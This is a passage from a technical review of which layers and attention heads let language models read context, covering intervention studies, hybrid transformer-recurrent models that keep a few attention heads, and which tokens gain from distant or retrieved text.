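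Paragraph questions needed more processing, and Mistral needed almost all of its layers. However, a failure under freezing is harder to interpret than a success. Heads in layer 28 were trained on vectors that had passed through 27 layers, so they may fail on vectors from layer 15 even if those vectors contain the necessary information.

### When the answering token reads

The noise test leaves the current token with only the information it received by layer k. If the model still answers correctly, the token already had enough information to answer. The swap test is weaker because the question mark after "Italy" may have received information about the country before the swap and could still pass it on. On capitals, the two tests gave similar depths, so the last token seems to have information about the country by about the layer where what is stored at "Italy" stops affecting the answer.

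But this task uses very little external context. The prompt supplies the country, and the model recalls the capital from its weights. SQuAD is a better test because the answer is in the paragraph. With noise, the models performed at chance until somewhere between layers 15 and 23, then improved sharply. Only Llama2 recovered fully. The other two apparently used most of the information they needed from the paragraph by the middle layers, but still used some of it in the upper layers. The random vectors themselves could also account for some of their lost performance, since heads that attend to them write meaningless information into the current token.

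*KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for passing a document between models, which also tests which layers the question and answer tokens need to read it in. One model reads the document and saves the keys and values it computes at every layer. A second model, either a copy of the first or one trained from the same base, receives only the question and the saved keys and values from some layers. It can attend to the document only in those layers.

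Among continuous blocks of layers, those from the middle of the network worked best. Shi and colleagues also selected separate layers, mainly by how much attention the question's tokens gave the document. The table shows F1 scores on HotpotQA for pairs of identical models, with selected layers before the slash and random layers after it.

| Model | No document | Document in the prompt | 30% of layers | 50% | 70% |
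|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.28 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.51 |

The choice of layers matters much more for some models than for others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.72 with the selected 70 percent of layers and 0.28 with a random 70 percent. Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well with a random half of its layers as with the selected half, which suggests that many different combinations of layers can bring in context.

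Giving a model access to a document in only a few layers can also be worse than giving it no access. When Qwen2.5-7B had access in 30 percent of its layers, it scored well below its result without the document. It was probably never trained on text that was visible in some layers and missing in others.

The selection results are only indirect evidence for the middle layers. The method can add a bonus for layers near the middle, but Shi and colleagues set it to zero for the Llama models after validation, so the selection depended on attention alone. The attention score also includes the document's first token, which may be an attention sink. The experiment with continuous blocks is better evidence about depth.

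Another of their experiments shows that attending to a document only in later layers may not be enough for questions that combine several passages. Shi and colleagues inserted the document's residual-stream vectors into the second model at a chosen layer, so the question's tokens could attend to them only from that layer up. On HotpotQA, which has such questions, this worked in Llama-3.1-8B when they put vectors from early layers into early layers, but performance dropped substantially when they inserted the vectors into later layers.

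### More attention in the middle layers after fine-tuning

Training can make a model rely more on supplied documents. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) examines where the extra attention appears. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. They trained one version on the questions alone and another with eight one-sentence documents before each question, all supporting the correct answer. They then gave both versions supporting documents and measured the attention from the answer's tokens to those documents.

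In layers 4 to 16 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained with documents attended to documents significantly more than the version trained without them, in all four subjects. The largest differences were also in the middle layers for the other model sizes tested. The two versions of Qwen3-1.7B also answered differently. Averaged over the subjects, the version trained with documents scored 79.6 percent when given supporting documents, while the version trained without them scored 68.3 percent. With misleading documents, they scored 17.7 and 32.2 percent, respectively.

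This agrees with the evidence from interventions that reading happens mainly in the middle layers, but it is based on attention mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues also report only the head with the highest average attention to the documents in each layer, which favours finding specialised heads. In a 16-head layer where every head starts at 0.2, the maximum rises by 0.4 if one head rises to 0.6. If all sixteen rise to 0.3, the maximum rises by only 0.1, although the layer's total attention increases four times as much. A broad increase in the later layers could therefore look small.

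The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relevant documents either, because the other version was fine-tuned without any documents. Some of the difference may come from training on the format. A version trained with irrelevant documents would be a better control. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained one for their accuracy tests but did not use it in this comparison.

They also fine-tuned only the attention parts of the model, or only the feed-forward networks, using relevant documents. In Qwen3-1.7B, training attention gave 9 points higher accuracy with supporting documents and 10 points lower accuracy with misleading ones. This is causal evidence that changes to attention increase reliance on context. It doesn't show which layers are responsible, because the training updated attention throughout the network.

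### Information moving towards the last token

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) uses a measure called conductance to estimate how much each position contributes to a prediction through each layer. The method gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the actual text. It multiplies the change in a layer's neurons at each step by the effect of that change on the predicted token's score, then adds up the results.

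The measurements covered 10-word windows from eight texts in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. In early layers, the last two words held about 30 to 40 percent of the importance, compared with 20 percent under an even spread. Their share rose in deeper layers, and in the final layer the last token held almost all the importance.

The final layer's result follows from the architecture, because the model predicts from the last token's vector alone. A word's entire influence passes through every layer, so a score for its total influence would be the same at every depth. The scores differ between layers, which suggests that conductance here shows where information is at each depth, after attention may have moved it from its original word.

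On this interpretation, information moves towards the last token gradually, without the sharp break that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found on capitals. The two results are compatible because an answer can fail suddenly when one essential fact is missing, even if the model gathers information steadily.

Rahimi and colleagues found that the profiles barely changed when they shuffled the words of a story, with correlations above 0.99. They conclude that the profiles come from the architecture, not the content. But all the profiles have a large peak at the end, which makes their correlations high even if there are smaller differences elsewhere. The windows are also very short. A repeat with 50 words gave similar patterns, but even 50 words fall within what Oskin counted as local text in the census.

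Early layers also gave content words more importance than function words, and this difference faded with depth. It has to disappear in the final layer, where only the last position counts. Each word appears once at each of the ten positions as the window moves, so every word's importance averages one tenth.

### Why a range of layers does not identify heads

Mistral-7B has 32 heads in each layer, so the top 30 percent of its layers contain about 320 heads. If noise in those layers doesn't change the answer, the model can do that task without any of those heads reading the earlier tokens. This is strong negative evidence because it covers every combination of those heads.

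But it leaves about 700 heads in the layers below. One head in layer 14 might fetch the country, or a hundred heads in layers 8 to 20 might each fetch part of it. Both cases would produce the same result if the reading ended at the same layer. An abrupt break suggests the model reads something essential within a few layers, but any number of heads in those layers could be responsible.

The break also shows only where the model no longer needs to bring in context. Noise at layer k affects every layer above it, so the experiment doesn't show how much context the layers far below the break brought in. A more direct test would block a few layers at a time from accessing the context and leave the rest unchanged, as hybrid models do permanently.

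In Oskin's census, the mix of nearby and distant attention barely changed with depth, so attention weights would not have revealed the break. Heads near the top can still attend to earlier text after a particular answer has stopped depending on it.

### Late layers that still read

For some tasks, late layers need to read the context. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) isolated windows of layers and removed individual attention connections in Qwen3-8B to test how it copies an entity's tokens. Two groups of layers in the second half of the network were necessary and sufficient for extracting the entity. Layers in the first half contributed indirectly by consistently attending to the same token position.

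The study also found that other context tokens had to attend to the entity for later tokens to copy it properly, but these other tokens usually did not store the entity unless they had a particular semantic relationship with it. They may provide information that helps later heads find the entity, much as an early head in an induction circuit records the previous token.

This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on capitals, because the second half of the network includes layers below the top 30 percent. The late-layer heads that Gema and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B are harder to reconcile with those results. But some of the 50 heads whose reading they disrupted may be in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show that late reading alone is responsible.

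Tasks probably differ in which layers bring context in because the model has different work to do after reading it. To name a capital, the model must read "Italy" early enough for later layers to recall "Rome". It can copy a name in a late layer, because the copied token needs no further processing. If the name has several tokens, the model also has to track which one comes next.

When a model writes a summary, each sentence may need another fact from the article, and the model also has to keep track of what it has already written. Noise removes information from both the article and the summary so far, leaving only the current token intact, and errors can accumulate over a long output. The loss on news summaries therefore doesn't show how much information the later layers were taking from the article.

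### Turning what was read into a prediction

Noise and skipping attention both prevent the current token from getting any more information from earlier tokens. On sums, though, noise in the last 10 percent of layers did no harm, while skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance at every depth. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention all the way through.

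The noise result makes that explanation doubtful for the last few layers, where the model could solve the sums without the contents of the earlier tokens. Skipping attention is a form of zero ablation, so it also removes the current token's attention to itself and any output the heads produce regardless of the input. Later layers may depend on that output, as they seemed to with the Gemma head, where replacing the output with its average had far less effect than removing it entirely.

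A late layer can thus be essential for producing an answer even if it reads nothing new from the context. An experiment by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* summarises, is consistent with this. They found that models are sensitive to skipping early and late layers but not middle ones. Skipping a layer removes its feed-forward network as well as its attention, and they describe the last stage of processing as sharpening the prediction. Models may still read the context in the middle layers, because when one is skipped, its neighbours may be able to do the same reading.

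When Shi and colleagues zeroed the vectors of selected tokens in two Llama models, they found a similar shift towards the last token. On multiple-choice questions, the last token's vector became the most important one in the later layers.

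## Models that keep only a few context-reading heads or layers

Researchers test whether a few context-reading heads or layers are enough by studying models in which only those few can attend to the whole text.

### How a hybrid model remembers

An ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so any head can attend to any of them. A hybrid model keeps them all in only some of its layers or heads. The others attend to a short window of recent tokens or compress the text into a fixed-size memory. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists current designs of both kinds. Gemma 3 mixes windowed layers with full-attention layers, while Jamba combines full attention with recurrent layers, which use a fixed-size memory. Recurrent layers also carry information between tokens, so in models with recurrent layers, attention is not the only way for earlier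 text to reach a later position.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, give the formulas for several recurrent designs. In the simplest, a head stores the past in a matrix S, which it updates at each token t and reads with a query:

Sₜ = γ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The vectors q, k and v are a query, key and value, as in an attention head. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes old entries fade. If γ is 0.99, an entry keeps less than 1 percent of its strength after 500 tokens. Newer designs let the fading depend on the token, or erase the old entry under a key before writing a new one, but the matrix stays the same size.

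Even without fading, entries interfere with one another. A query that matches the key for the museum's opening hour returns "nine" plus a share of every value whose key points in a similar direction. If each key is a list of 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can be at right angles to one another, so some keys from a long document must overlap. The memory may lose the exact hour but still record that the text is about museums.

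### Ten heads out of 512

Of the hybrids in this literature, the one Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) built in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* uses attention most sparingly. They started with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads, and tested it on looking up the value paired with a key in a list. They set each head's output to zero in turn and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell. Then they kept the top-ranked heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and left the feed-forward networks in place.

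In training, the new heads first learned to reproduce the output of the original layers, and then the whole model learned to match the original model's next-token probabilities. Training used 12 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048.

The table shows accuracy in percent on five tasks that Bick and colleagues class as retrieval-heavy. In Lambada, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In MMLU it answers exam questions, in GSM8K it solves school arithmetic problems, and in SWDE it extracts facts from web pages. The last column compares each model's average with the original model's.

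| Attention heads | Lambada | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Key-value lookup | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 99.0 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 95.8% |
| 512, retrained | 56.0 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 75.3 | 99.4 | 98.2% |
| 512, original | 60.1 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 | 100% |

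In the Llama hybrid, ten attention heads, or 2 percent of the total, recover 95.0 percent of the original model's average score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10 of 336 heads recover 96.4 percent. On six further tests of general knowledge and common sense, the Llama hybrid matched the original without any attention heads.

The average mostly reflects exact lookup, since key-value lookup and SWDE account for 89 percent of the points that the ten heads add. On Lambada, the ten heads recover only 3.5 of the 9.4 points that separate the attention-free model from the original. Part of that gap comes from the retraining, since the retrained model with all 512 heads also scores only 56.0. Lambada is the most similar of these tasks to continuing a novel. The model without attention heads gets half of the Lambada answers right, so the recurrent heads apparently supply much of the context that this task needs.

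The lookup also depends on the recurrent heads. Bick and colleagues removed heads one at a time from the hybrid with 20 attention heads. Lookup accuracy fell below 70 percent when they removed any one of 11 attention heads or any one of 5 recurrent heads, out of 492. Removing one of those five recurrent heads cut accuracy to 1.6 percent. Shrinking the recurrent memory from 64 dimensions to 4 also lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 72.6 percent.

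### What retraining can move

The ten heads are enough in a model that was trained on 12 billion tokens to adapt to having only ten. The original model may have used many more, and the remaining heads may have learned the functions of the removed ones during this training. The result therefore shows that a few heads can be enough after retraining, but not that the original model relied on only those few.

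A comparison in the same study suggests that such movement happens. Bick and colleagues also built hybrids that kept four evenly spaced attention layers in full, for a total of 128 heads. The table also shows how many of the ten top-ranked heads each layout contains.

| Layers that keep attention | Top-ten heads included | Retrieval-heavy tasks, share of original |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 5 | 96.3% |
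| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 4 | 97.8% |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 2 | 98.3% |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 2 | 89.3% |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 1 | 92.9% |

The best layout drops 8 of the 10 heads ranked most important. It keeps only 5 of the top 40, while the worst layout keeps 11. This suggests that either heads that mattered little for lookup in the original model can take over that role, or the ranking was not very good.

Even after retraining, the choice of heads matters. A hybrid that kept the 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11, none of them in the top ten, reached 82.1 percent, well below the hybrid that kept the ten chosen heads. The original model's organisation seems to determine where retrieval is easiest to preserve. Giving ten random heads the same training would be a better control, but Bick and colleagues didn't include that test.

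Their ranking also doesn't show how many heads the original model needed. Removing a single head leaves accuracy at 6.1 percent for the top-ranked head and 18.1 percent for the fortieth. If the ranking test was as easy as the lookup benchmark, on which the original model scores 99.3 percent, then each of those forty heads was necessary, and the retrained hybrid works without thirty of them. But the scores level off towards the end of the list, so the test may have been much harder, and the original model may have scored not far above 18 percent with all its heads intact.

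### Taking attention out of finished hybrids

One way to avoid the objection is to remove attention from a trained hybrid model without retraining it. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, did this with two sizes of RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, all three models scored 0 percent on a needle-in-a-haystack test with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

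They then kept only the lowest-entropy heads in each attention layer, those with the most sharply focused attention, choosing them while the model ran. They report that Jamba retrieves almost perfectly with 5 of 32 heads per layer, about 15 percent, but they also say that accuracy stayed at 100 percent only down to 27 heads and then declined, with a sudden collapse at 6 heads in one passage and at 4 in another. Five heads are therefore close to the point of failure. The selected heads can also change as the model runs, so the result doesn't show that any fixed set of five is enough. Low entropy is a doubtful criterion, because a head that puts all its attention on an attention sink has very low entropy but reads nothing.

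The same 15 percent of heads preserved "84% MMLU performance", according to the paper's abstract. Elsewhere, Michalak and Abreu report that MMLU fell by 6 points with the reduced set and by about 42 with no attention. The 84 percent may be the share of the loss that the remaining heads prevent, which would be about 86 percent (36 of 42 points). It cannot be the share of the original score that remained, because a 6-point fall leaves 84 percent only if the intact model scored 37.5, and that model could not have lost 42 points. On GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, removing all attention lowered the score by only 6.6 points.

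Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends only on attention and not on the recurrent layers. But zeroing every attention head also disrupts the input that the recurrent layers receive from earlier layers, so a retrieval score of zero doesn't show that the recurrent layers contribute nothing.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) avoided the problem by swapping activations instead of deleting them. Their questions need two lookups. A story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and the model has to say where the ball is. They copied the last token's residual-stream vector from this story into a second story where Alice is in the garden. If the model then leans towards "garden", the vector was carrying "Alice" as a key for the second lookup. If it leans towards "office", the second lookup had already happened.

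In Nemotron-H, the recurrent layers helped carry the key forward, and the attention layers used it to find a location in the context. Only 4 of the model's 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention, but they accounted for 95 percent of the increase in the answer's score. At the layer with the largest increase, eight heads produced most of the effect.

Attention does most of the retrieval in these hybrid models, but recurrent layers can also retrieve. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, where no attention head could pass it on. In four of the seven hybrids they tested, this multiplied the odds of the model answering with the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7.

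### Concentration that comes from the design

Michalak and Abreu did not retrain their models, but the models had combined recurrent and attention layers from the start. The recurrent layers never had to learn exact lookup because the attention layers could do it. Their findings about how the layers divide the work may therefore not apply to a transformer with attention in every layer.

Qiao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training an ordinary transformer and six hybrids from scratch on the same data. The hybrids alternate full-attention layers with either windowed-attention or recurrent layers. The transformer in the main experiments had about 217 million parameters.

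In each finished hybrid, the researchers limited one type of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens of context. Limiting the full-attention layers sharply raised the long-context loss, which measures how badly the model predicts long government reports. Limiting the other layers barely changed it, even when those layers were recurrent and could in principle carry information from any distance.

They also tested where information about a needle appears. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the needle from the last token's vector, and measured how much accuracy improved over the layer below. In the hybrids, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network, while in the ordinary transformer it rose steadily across the middle layers. A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, but the contrast suggests that the same information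 arrives in a few large steps when few layers can retrieve it and in many small steps when every layer can.

Kale and colleagues found a similar difference when they calculated the effective number of attention layers, as defined earlier, from each layer's share of the rise in the answer's score. The effective number was 1.7 to 2.0 in hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, and 2.9 to 8.0 in models with attention in every layer. The hybrids used nearly all their attention layers in the relevant part of the network, while the ordinary transformers used a small part of theirs. Hybrids therefore look more concentrated by number of layers used, but less concentrated relative to the number of attention layers they have.

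In Qiao's hybrids, retrieval heads in the full-attention layers developed later when the windowed layers had a window of 2,048 tokens than when they had a window of 128. The larger window already covered most of the text that helps predict the next token, so the full-attention layers could improve predictions less by attending further back.

### Longer texts need more attention layers

The ten-head result comes from models retrained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At greater lengths, even half of the attention layers can be too few. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted half of the attention layers in Qwen3-8B to recurrent ones. To choose which layers to keep, they limited each layer in turn to a 2,048-token window and measured the loss on five kinds of task at 32,000 tokens: exact recall, answering from retrieved documents, learning from many examples, writing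 with citations, and ranking passages. The most important layers were 13 to 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 38 to 52 of 64 in Qwen3-32B.

On texts of 128,000 tokens, hybrids that kept the most important half of the layers reached 82 percent of the transformer's score, while hybrids that kept every second layer reached 52 percent. At 8,000 tokens, the two layouts were only about 6 points apart. The difference was largest when the model had to find and reproduce exact strings. All of these models had further training, so even after the remaining layers had a chance to adapt, the better hybrids scored 18 percent below the transformer on the long texts.

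Choosing individual heads may preserve performance with less full attention than choosing whole layers. *HydraHead* (2026) kept full attention in the heads of Qwen3-1.7B that matter most for retrieval and used linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory, in the rest. With seven linear heads for each full-attention head, the model matched the overall performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for each full-attention layer. But when Qiao and colleagues trained models from scratch, mixing the two types of attention within a layer had no advantage. Perhaps choosing heads helps only when a trained model already has heads that matter for retrieval.

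The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid model in which some layers use full attention and the others store summaries of earlier chunks of text. Raising the share of full-attention layers to one half improved general performance but lowered long-context retrieval.

Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, studied six much larger hybrids, with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. Without retraining the models, they limited each remaining full-attention layer to reading recent tokens, the start of the text and a fixed number of the most relevant tokens. Accuracy held on 21 long-context datasets. These layers apparently need to read only a small part of a long text at each step, as long as a selection step picks the right part from the whole text.

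### Several steps, many examples and summaries

Limited attention falls short most clearly on multi-step questions. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 150 million parameters on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to repeat the tokens that followed a given phrase. Hybrids learned this from fewer examples than transformers did, and even one attention block after every four recurrent blocks made a large difference. In the second, the model had to find a token in a sequence of 200 and then name its position. Hybrids needed about 12 million examples, about 5 million more than the best transformer, and purely recurrent models failed to learn the task within 20 million. Adding attention blocks narrowed the gap between hybrids and transformers.

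*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that conventional hybrid blocks have a limited ability to compose functions, a task in which each lookup depends on the previous result, as in the museum relay. A model with few attention layers has few chances to do lookups in sequence. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their lookup test may miss components that multi-step retrieval needs.

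Hybrid models that keep only some attention layers can nearly match a transformer on long written reasoning. After the same fine-tuning, the best 8-billion-parameter hybrid that Chattopadhyay and colleagues built averaged 56.8 on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science, coding and tool use, while the transformer averaged 57.4. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 63.0 and 64.1. These hybrids kept half of their attention layers, selected partly for retrieval, so the results are weak evidence about a model with only ten heads. Writing out intermediate results may also help, because the model can do one lookup at a time and add each result to the text.

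There is less evidence on learning from examples. In Michalak and Abreu's test, each MMLU prompt contained five solved examples, and the large loss without attention could come from failing to use them, failing to read the answer options, or both. *Priming* averages its layer scores over tasks with many examples and four other kinds of task, so the scores can't show whether learning from examples depends on the same layers as exact recall.

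Summarising is even harder to assess. Qiao and colleagues tested models with up to 665 million parameters on LongBench, which includes summarising, question answering and other tasks. At 16,000 tokens, their largest transformer averaged 18.4, and the matching hybrid, which has full attention in half of its layers, averaged 17.5. Because these scores are so low and average the tasks together, a loss on summaries could easily go unnoticed.

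## Which next tokens are predicted better with context

Averaging over tokens can hide the effect of context as much as averaging over tasks can. If a distant chapter makes one word in a hundred much easier to predict and doesn't affect the rest, the model's average surprisal barely changes. Researchers therefore compare context gain across kinds of token, and usually conclude that informative tokens gain most. But these studies use "informative" in at least four senses, which apply to different tokens.

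### Four meanings of "informative"

A token can be informative because it is rare in the language, is a content word, has high surprisal, or appears in the distant context but not in the local text.

The table uses an invented sentence from late in a novel, "She gave the sextant to Okafor." "She" refers to the ship's captain, whom an early chapter introduced as a woman. Okafor's name last appeared 3,000 tokens earlier, and the book has not mentioned a sextant before. The table compares a model's predictions given only the last 500 tokens with its predictions given the book so far, treating each word as one token.

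| Token | Probability, local text | Probability, whole book | Surprisal, local text | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.90 nats | 0.69 nats |
| the | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.82 nats | 0.02 nats |
| sextant | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.21 nats | 0 |
| Okafor | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 7.60 nats | 5.99 nats |

"Okafor" is informative in all four senses and has a large gain. "Sextant" is a rare content word with even higher surprisal, but it has no gain because nothing earlier in the book makes it more predictable. "She" is a common function word, but it has a larger gain than "sextant" because the early chapter shows that the captain is a woman.

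Surprisal also limits the gain. No probability can exceed 1, so

gain ≤ −log p(token | local text)

The rest of the book can lower the surprisal of "the" by at most 0.82 nats here, but it could lower that of "Okafor" by up to 7.60. Tokens with high surprisal tend to show larger gains partly because they have more room to improve. Most function words have little room because they are usually easy to predict from the local text.

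### How far back each kind of word depends

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers later replaced. They limited the trained model to the most recent tokens and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. Perplexity was only 1 percent higher with the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 tokens of Wikipedia, than with the full context.

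How far back the model used context varied greatly with the word being predicted. For determiners such as "the", it relied only on the last 10 tokens. Removing text much further back made its predictions of nouns and verbs worse. Context beyond the last 50 tokens didn't improve predictions of frequent words, while infrequent words needed more than 200 tokens.

"Infrequent" words here are those that occur fewer than 800 times in the training text. In the newspaper data, that means any word less common than about one in 1,100, which includes many ordinary nouns. The results for infrequent words and for content words may therefore be largely the same result.

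### Words removed and words predicted

Khandelwal and colleagues also deleted words from the context. Deleting all content words more than 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 percent, compared with 17 percent for deleting the same number of random words. Deleting function words raised it by about 15 percent, roughly as much as deleting random words. Beyond 20 tokens, only deleting content words had a sizeable effect.

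That experiment concerns the words the model reads, whereas the results on determiners and nouns concern the words it predicts. In the novel, the distant noun "woman" could help the model predict "She", so deleting it would make a pronoun harder to predict. Evidence that a model depends on the nouns in its context therefore doesn't show that context improves the prediction of nouns most.

Deleting words also produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, and this could raise perplexity even if the deleted words carried no useful information. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided the problem by training a new model for each kind of altered context. Their transformers had the architecture of GPT-2 and learned from Wikipedia. Each model received 512 tokens of extra text, altered in one particular way, followed by intact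 local text. With loss meaning average surprisal, they calculated

share of information lost = (loss with altered extra text − loss with intact extra text) ÷ (loss with no extra text − loss with intact extra text)

O'Connor and Andreas found that deleting everything except the nouns from the context removed less than 15 percent of the usable information. Predictions even improved at the positions furthest from the altered text. O'Connor and Andreas also tested a context of nouns and verbs, which should preserve at least as much information because it includes all the nouns.

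The nouns give the model more than a general topic. When O'Connor and Andreas replaced the extra text with an earlier stretch of the same article, the model lost 55 percent of the information in nearby positions and 69 percent further away. Shuffling all the extra words removed 41 percent nearby and 84 percent further away, so word order matters too.

These are shares of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4 percent, or about 0.04 nats per token. Without 15 percent of that improvement, the average loss would be only 0.006 nats per token higher. The figure is also an average over all predicted tokens, so we can't tell from it whether most of the improvement was on names.

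### Tokens that gain beyond 2,000 tokens

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the Routing Transformer on longer texts, using books from Project Gutenberg. The model has 490 million parameters and accepts about 8,000 tokens. Its overall perplexity stopped improving beyond 2,000 tokens of context, but its perplexity on some groups of tokens kept improving.

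Longer context most clearly helped predict tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, about a tenth of those tested. Their perplexity fell steadily as the context grew to 8,000 tokens, and rose again when Sun and colleagues deleted the earlier occurrences. Deleting distant occurrences made no difference if the same token also appeared in the last 2,000 tokens.

Rarity alone had a much weaker effect. Sun and colleagues classed the most common tenth of the vocabulary as frequent and everything else as infrequent. For infrequent tokens, extending the context from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens lowered perplexity from about 1,200 to 1,180, an improvement of less than 0.02 nats. Adding more context raised perplexity back to 1,200.

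Context can also help a model predict a token that the context doesn't contain. In the novel *Keith of the Border*, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V", and the previous heading was 2,300 tokens back. When Sun and colleagues changed that heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the surprisal of the correct numeral rose by more than 10 nats. The model had apparently learned to count up from the previous chapter number.

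Most of the improvement came from fiction and from books with continuous text rather than magazines and collections. Only the top two of the model's 22 layers could select distant tokens by their content, while the others used windows of 256 tokens. The flat average may therefore be due more to this design's weakness than to a lack of useful information in the books.

### With and without a retrieved document

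Li, Guo and Kumar (2022), in *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling*, compared two models of the same size, one trained with retrieved text and one without. Each model predicted 64 tokens of a web page from up to 448 preceding tokens. The first model could also attend to a related passage of 512 tokens from another text. Li and colleagues excluded passages that shared more than eight consecutive tokens with the target, so the model could not copy a long stretch.

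They grouped the target tokens by word class and by whether each one also appeared in the retrieved passage, the input, both or neither. The table shows the percentage improvement in log-likelihood from retrieval.

| Word class | In retrieved text only | In both | In input only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns, singular | 35.9% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 20.4% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
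| Common nouns, singular | 16.2% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adjectives | 13.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Verbs, base form | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Prepositions | 3.3% | 1.8% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Determiners | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Retrieved context improves predictions of nouns and numbers most, and of prepositions, conjunctions and determiners least. This holds only if the retrieved passage contains the token. A proper noun that appears in neither the passage nor the input gains practically nothing. If the input already contains the name, the gain falls from 35.9 to 8.1 percent, because the model can get the name from there.

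The percentages understate the difference between names and function words, because names usually have higher surprisal without retrieval. If a name has a surprisal of 6 nats without retrieval, a 35.9 percent improvement lowers it by 2.15 nats. For a determiner with a surprisal of 1 nat, a 3.3 percent improvement lowers it by only 0.03 nats.

However, a passage that contains the right name is probably about the right subject, so it may help in ways other than supplying the name. Li and colleagues also compared a model trained with retrieval to one trained without it, whereas context gain compares the same model with and without the context. Storing facts in its weights helps a model more when it is trained without retrieval, so they probably found smaller differences than they would have by removing the passage from the model trained to use it.

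### Doubling an already long context

Later models keep improving with much longer contexts. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters that accept at least 100,000 tokens. They repeatedly doubled the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens and recorded whether the probability of each token in six books rose or fell. The table gives the range across the three models.

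| Context length | Tokens that improved | Tokens that got worse | Average gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 52.6–55.0% | 43.7–45.3% | 0.026–0.033 nats |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 52.0–54.1% | 43.8–45.8% | 0.022–0.029 nats |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 49.2–54.7% | 41.8–45.2% | 0.016–0.021 nats |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 45.8–50.1% | 39.8–44.2% | 0.013–0.016 nats |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 39.8–45.3% | 35.4–41.8% | 0.008–0.009 nats |

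The average gains are differences in average surprisal, which Hu and colleagues label perplexity even though their formula doesn't take the exponential.

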